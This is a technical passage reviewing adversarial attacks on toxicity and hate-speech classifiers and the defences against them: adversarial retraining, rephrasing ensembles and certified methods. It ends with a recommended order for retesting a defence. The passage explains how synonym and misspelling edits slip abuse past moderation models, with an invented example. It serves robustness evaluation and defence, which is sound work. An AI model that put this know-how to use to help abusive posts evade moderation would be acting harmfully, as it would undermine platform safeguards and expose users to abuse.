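Bespalov and colleagues ran ToxicTrap again on the retrained classifiers, so the search could look for new edits.

| Classifier | Attack used in training | Success rate: before, after | Queries: before, after | Words changed: before, after |
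|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | ToxicTrap, deletion ranking | 71.46%, 21.97% | 48, 70 | 19%, 29% |
| Tweets | ToxicTrap, masking ranking | 72.23%, 11.17% | 48, 75 | 19%, 33% |
| Tweets | Five other attacks | 72.23%, 6.08% | 48, 78 | 19%, 33% |
| Jigsaw, two classes | ToxicTrap, masking ranking | 99.27%, 60.28% | 48, 104 | 7%, 13% |
| Jigsaw, multilabel | ToxicTrap, masking ranking | 98.75%, 71.70% | 49, 91 | 7%, 12% |

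The paper lists the search behind the 11.17 percent as masking in one table and deletion in another, but the improvement on tweets is large either way. The improvement on the Jigsaw comments is much smaller, and one possible reason is that Davidson and colleagues collected the tweets with a fixed list of words, so retraining may have fewer insults and substitutes to cover in the tweets.

The retrained two-class Jigsaw classifier also still misses many unedited toxic comments. Its published recall averages the share of toxic comments it flags and the share of benign comments it passes. This average rose from 0.794 to 0.811 with retraining, which suggests that the share of toxic comments flagged rose from about 60 to 63 percent. If someone attacked every toxic comment it flagged, the classifier would miss about 75 percent of all toxic comments, compared with 99.6 percent before retraining.

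Training on five attacks gave the lowest attack success rate on tweets, but recall on ordinary tweets fell from 0.710 to 0.641. Training on ToxicTrap alone had raised it slightly, to 0.723. These figures average recall over benign, offensive and hateful tweets with equal weight, so they don't show which class the fall came from, and a platform needs to know that. If it came entirely from the hateful class, about 30 of the 145 hateful test tweets would have lost their correct label, perhaps only to become "offensive". If it came entirely from the benign class, the classifier would be wrongly flagging an additional fifth or so of all benign tweets.

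The AUC hardly changed (0.935 before, 0.932 after), so the classifier still ranks tweets about as well as it did. A different rule for turning scores into labels might therefore recover much of the lost recall.

The five attacks used to train the classifier already included the kinds of edit ToxicTrap makes, although Bespalov and colleagues describe ToxicTrap as an unseen attack. Of those five, TextBugger makes the same four kinds of misspelling, and A2T takes its synonyms from the same 20 nearest neighbours. The 6.08 percent therefore shows that the defence works against a new combination of known edits.

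The retest also used only ranked searches. Bespalov and colleagues didn't try beam search, which had found many more working edits against the original tweet classifier and might do the same against the retrained one.

### Why old edits flatter a defence

Resubmitting old adversarial examples to the defended classifier is a transfer attack, because they were made against the old version. This tests only one edit per text, and retraining may have taught the classifier to recognise that exact edit.

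The table gives invented scores for "You are a clueless clown" before and after retraining, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Edit | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| "clown" becomes "jester" | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| "clown" becomes "buffoon" | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| "clown" becomes "clwon" | 0.58 | 0.41 |

The first search found that "jester" got past the classifier, so the tester saved that version. When the tester resubmits it, the retrained classifier flags it, and the weakness seems to be gone. But a new search would find the misspelling "clwon", which gets past the retrained classifier even though it didn't get past the original.

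Old edits can stop working even without a defence. Each of TaeBench's edited Jigsaw comments had fooled one of Zhu and colleagues' own DistilBERT models, but another DistilBERT model with ordinary training on Jigsaw data missed only 74.99 percent of them. A tester who resubmits only edits that worked before starts from a success rate of 100 percent, so a change that doesn't make the classifier more robust could seem to block about a quarter of them.

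Zhu and colleagues then retrained DistilBERT with TaeBench's training portion and resubmitted the test portion. They also tried adding benign comments that an attack had edited to cause false alarms.

| Training data | Edited toxic texts missed | Edited benign texts flagged | F1 on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments only | 74.99% | 56.38% | 81.38% |
| With unfiltered toxic edits | 16.55% | 76.31% | 79.24% |
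| With TaeBench | 14.58% | 75.05% | 80.41% |
| With TaeBench and benign edits | 12.66% | 65.52% | 81.87% |
| With TaeBench and benign edits, balanced | 16.29% | 53.02% | 82.04% |

Training on TaeBench cut the classifier's miss rate by 60 percentage points, but the classifier then flagged three-quarters of the edited benign texts. Its balanced accuracy on the edited texts (the average of the share of toxic texts caught and the share of benign texts passed) was 55.19 percent, while a classifier that flagged everything would score 50. F1 on ordinary comments fell by only 1 point, so testing on ordinary comments alone would not have revealed the problem.

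The training portion had about 198,000 edited toxic texts and about 1,500 edited benign ones. Zhu and colleagues corrected the imbalance by repeating the benign texts. The false-alarm rate then fell to 53.02 percent, slightly below the original rate, while the miss rate rose by less than 4 points compared with the unbalanced version. Filtering the toxic edits for quality made much less difference than adding the benign ones.

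The results for Detoxify are similar. Training on TaeBench lowered the miss rate from 54.28 to 23.25 percent and raised the false-alarm rate from 1.59 to 23.02 percent. With balanced benign edits, the miss rate was 22.92 percent and the false-alarm rate was 3.97 percent. Zhu and colleagues describe these as Jigsaw results, but the false-alarm rates correspond to 2, 29 and 5 texts out of 126. The test set has 126 edited benign tweets and 1,575 edited benign Jigsaw comments, so the false-alarm rates probably come from the tweets and are much less precise than rates based on the Jigsaw comments would be.

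Zhu and colleagues conclude that training on TaeBench improves resistance to unseen attacks, but they don't describe splitting the 25 attack recipes so that the training and test texts came from different ones. They also didn't run a new attack search on the retrained classifiers.

The ToxicTrap and TaeBench papers both retrained a two-class DistilBERT classifier on Jigsaw data, so their two kinds of retest can be roughly compared. The miss rate on old edits fell by about four-fifths, from 74.99 to 14.58 percent, while the success rate of a fresh search fell by about two-fifths, from 99.27 to 60.28 percent. One would expect such a gap if old edits make a defence look stronger than it is, though part of it may be due to TaeBench's training data covering more attacks. A fresh run of HotFlip on Ebrahimi and colleagues' retrained news classifier also succeeded on most attempts.

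### Combining several models

A platform can average the scores of several classifiers, so that an edit has to lower the average and not just one score. This helps when the classifiers make different mistakes. An attacker can still run a search, though, by using the average as the score to lower.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, average over different wordings of a text as well as over models. Their system uses a language model, LLaMA, to rephrase each text several times, then scores every version. The idea is that an edit chosen for its exact wording probably won't survive rephrasing.

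The full system, ARHOCD, combines five classifiers. It learns to give less weight to rephrased texts on which the classifiers disagree, and to classifiers whose scores vary widely between wordings. It also uses adversarial training, with separate data for the classifiers and the network that sets the weights.

Chai and colleagues tested their approach on 998 comments labelled for hate speech (ETHOS), 10,319 posts from a white supremacist forum, and 6,425 tweets labelled as rumour or not (PHEME). The main text gives figures only for PHEME, and the other results are in appendices. The ETHOS test set has only 100 comments, fewer than half of them hateful, so a success rate measured there would be imprecise.

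The table shows success rates on PHEME. TFAdjusted is a stricter version of TextFooler. TREPAT has a language model rephrase parts of the text, then searches for a combination of the suggested edits. ExplainDrive finds the important words with a tool for explaining classifiers, then edits those words.

| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
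| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Cleaning by a language model | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Rephrasing, BERT only | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Rephrasing, five classifiers | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

Rephrasing helped against all four attacks, and using five classifiers helped further. Adversarial training did little, although it had helped a lot on ToxicTrap's tweets. These results don't show how well rephrasing would work on insults, because whether a tweet is a rumour depends on what it claims, while abuse often depends on a few words. A language model that softens an insult while rephrasing it could even help the poster evade the classifier.

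Chai and colleagues say they assume an attacker who knows the details of the detector. Their description of this first experiment doesn't make clear whether they ran new attacks against each defended system. In their second experiment, which tests the full ARHOCD system, they edited the test texts in advance and gave the same ones to every defence. Replaying the same texts doesn't show what an attacker could do by searching against ARHOCD itself.

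For this second experiment, ARHOCD was trained on texts edited with DeepWordBug, TFAdjusted and TREPAT. In testing, the attack success rate was 10.6 percent for those three attacks and 13.2 percent for ExplainDrive, which had been kept out of training. ExplainDrive's success rates against the two best rival defences were 15.1 and 15.4 percent. On the three known attacks, ARHOCD's accuracy was 2.3 percentage points above that of the best rival.

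Using several models mattered most against the new attack, ExplainDrive. When Chai and colleagues kept only BERT, ExplainDrive's success rate rose from 13.2 to 30.7 percent, while the rate for the known attacks rose from 10.6 to 14.9 percent. A retest that covered only the known attacks would have made BERT alone look almost as good as the several models together.

Chai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability of a correct verdict. If the scores of the different wordings have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the threshold is $\varepsilon$, and there are $N$ rephrased texts plus the original, then

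$$P(\text{correct}) \ge 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)(\mu-\varepsilon)^2}.$$

For a toxic text with $\mu = 0.7$, $\sigma = 0.3$, a threshold of 0.5 and nine rephrased texts, the bound is 77.5 percent. But the formula assumes that the scores vary independently, and a classifier that misclassifies one wording of a comment will often misclassify the others. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average would never fall below 0.045. The bound would then be negative and guarantee nothing, however many times the system rephrased the text. The formula also assumes that the mean is on the correct side of the threshold. If the classifier doesn't recognise an insult and the language model keeps it in every version, the mean may be on the wrong side.

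### Proving that a verdict can't change

A failed search doesn't prove that no working edit exists. A certified method does prove this, for a defined set of edits. If $S(x)$ is the set of allowed versions of a text $x$, the certificate guarantees that

$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ in } S(x).$$

A search that stays within $S(x)$ can't succeed on a certified text, however many queries it uses. If a method certifies 40 percent of the toxic comments that a classifier flags, such a search can succeed on at most 60 percent of the flagged comments. The share of flagged comments that are vulnerable within $S(x)$ is therefore at least the attack's success rate and at most the share left uncertified.

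One common approach makes many random variants of a text, classifies each one, and takes the majority verdict. Some methods create the variants by hiding words. Suppose that each variant of an $n$-word text shows $k$ words chosen at random. If an attacker changes $d$ words, the only variants affected are those that show at least one changed word. Their share is

$$\beta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

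If the classifier calls a share $p$ of the variants toxic and $p - \beta > 0.5$, changing any $d$ words can't overturn the verdict. The method estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

For a 20-word tweet with six words visible in each variant, changing one word affects 30 percent of the variants, so $p$ has to be above 0.8. A tweet with several insults might reach that. But if only one word makes the tweet toxic, a classifier that needs to see that word would call only 30 percent of the variants toxic, and the majority verdict would be "benign" even without an attack. The defence would therefore make the classifier miss some of the abuse it used to catch.

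Showing more words doesn't solve this. The share of variants that show the insult equals the share that an edit to the insult can change, so $p - \beta$ is zero for every $k$. Zero is the correct value when the edit removes the insult.

A guarantee suits abuse detection better if it covers only substitutes that keep the insult. SAFER, one of the defences in Chai and colleagues' comparison, gives each word a set of synonyms and creates the variants by choosing from those sets. The guarantee doesn't cover a misspelling or rare insult missing from the sets. If a set lists "organisations" as a substitute for "idiots", certifying the toxic verdict on a sentence containing "idiots" means also calling the harmless version with "organisations" toxic.

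On the PHEME rumour dataset, SAFER lowered the success rate of TFAdjusted from 58.3 to 47.2 percent and that of ExplainDrive from 75.0 to 61.4 percent. SAFER didn't help against TREPAT, which rephrases whole passages. These attack success rates don't show how many texts SAFER could certify. The ToxicTrap and TaeBench experiments include no certified method, so they don't show what such a method could guarantee on abusive comments or how much accuracy it would lose.

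### The order of a retest

The tester should start with the cheap checks, because a defence that fails them doesn't need an expensive search.

1. **Ordinary accuracy.** Run the old and new versions on the same unedited comments and report recall for each class separately. If the defence involved retraining, also retrain a copy without the adversarial examples, to see how much changes without them.
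2. **False alarms.** Measure them on ordinary benign comments and on edited ones. If the defence has raised the rate on ordinary comments, adjust the threshold to restore the old rate, then measure recall again.
3. **A fresh search with a known attack.** Run it on the complete system, including any filter or added models, with the same seed texts and limits on edits as before. The attack will need a larger query budget, since ToxicTrap's average on the two-class Jigsaw classifier rose from 48 to 104 queries after retraining. Human judges should check the new successes too. Attacks on a stronger classifier tend to change more words, so they may remove the abuse more often. If the defence rephrases texts at random, the tester should submit each successful text several times.
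4. **A fresh search with an attack not used in training.** It should make different kinds of edit. After training on synonyms and ordinary typos, for example, the tester could use ANTHRO's spellings from real posts, or a program that rewrites whole sentences. If the tester then adds the successful edits to the training data, that attack is no longer new, and the next retest needs a different one.
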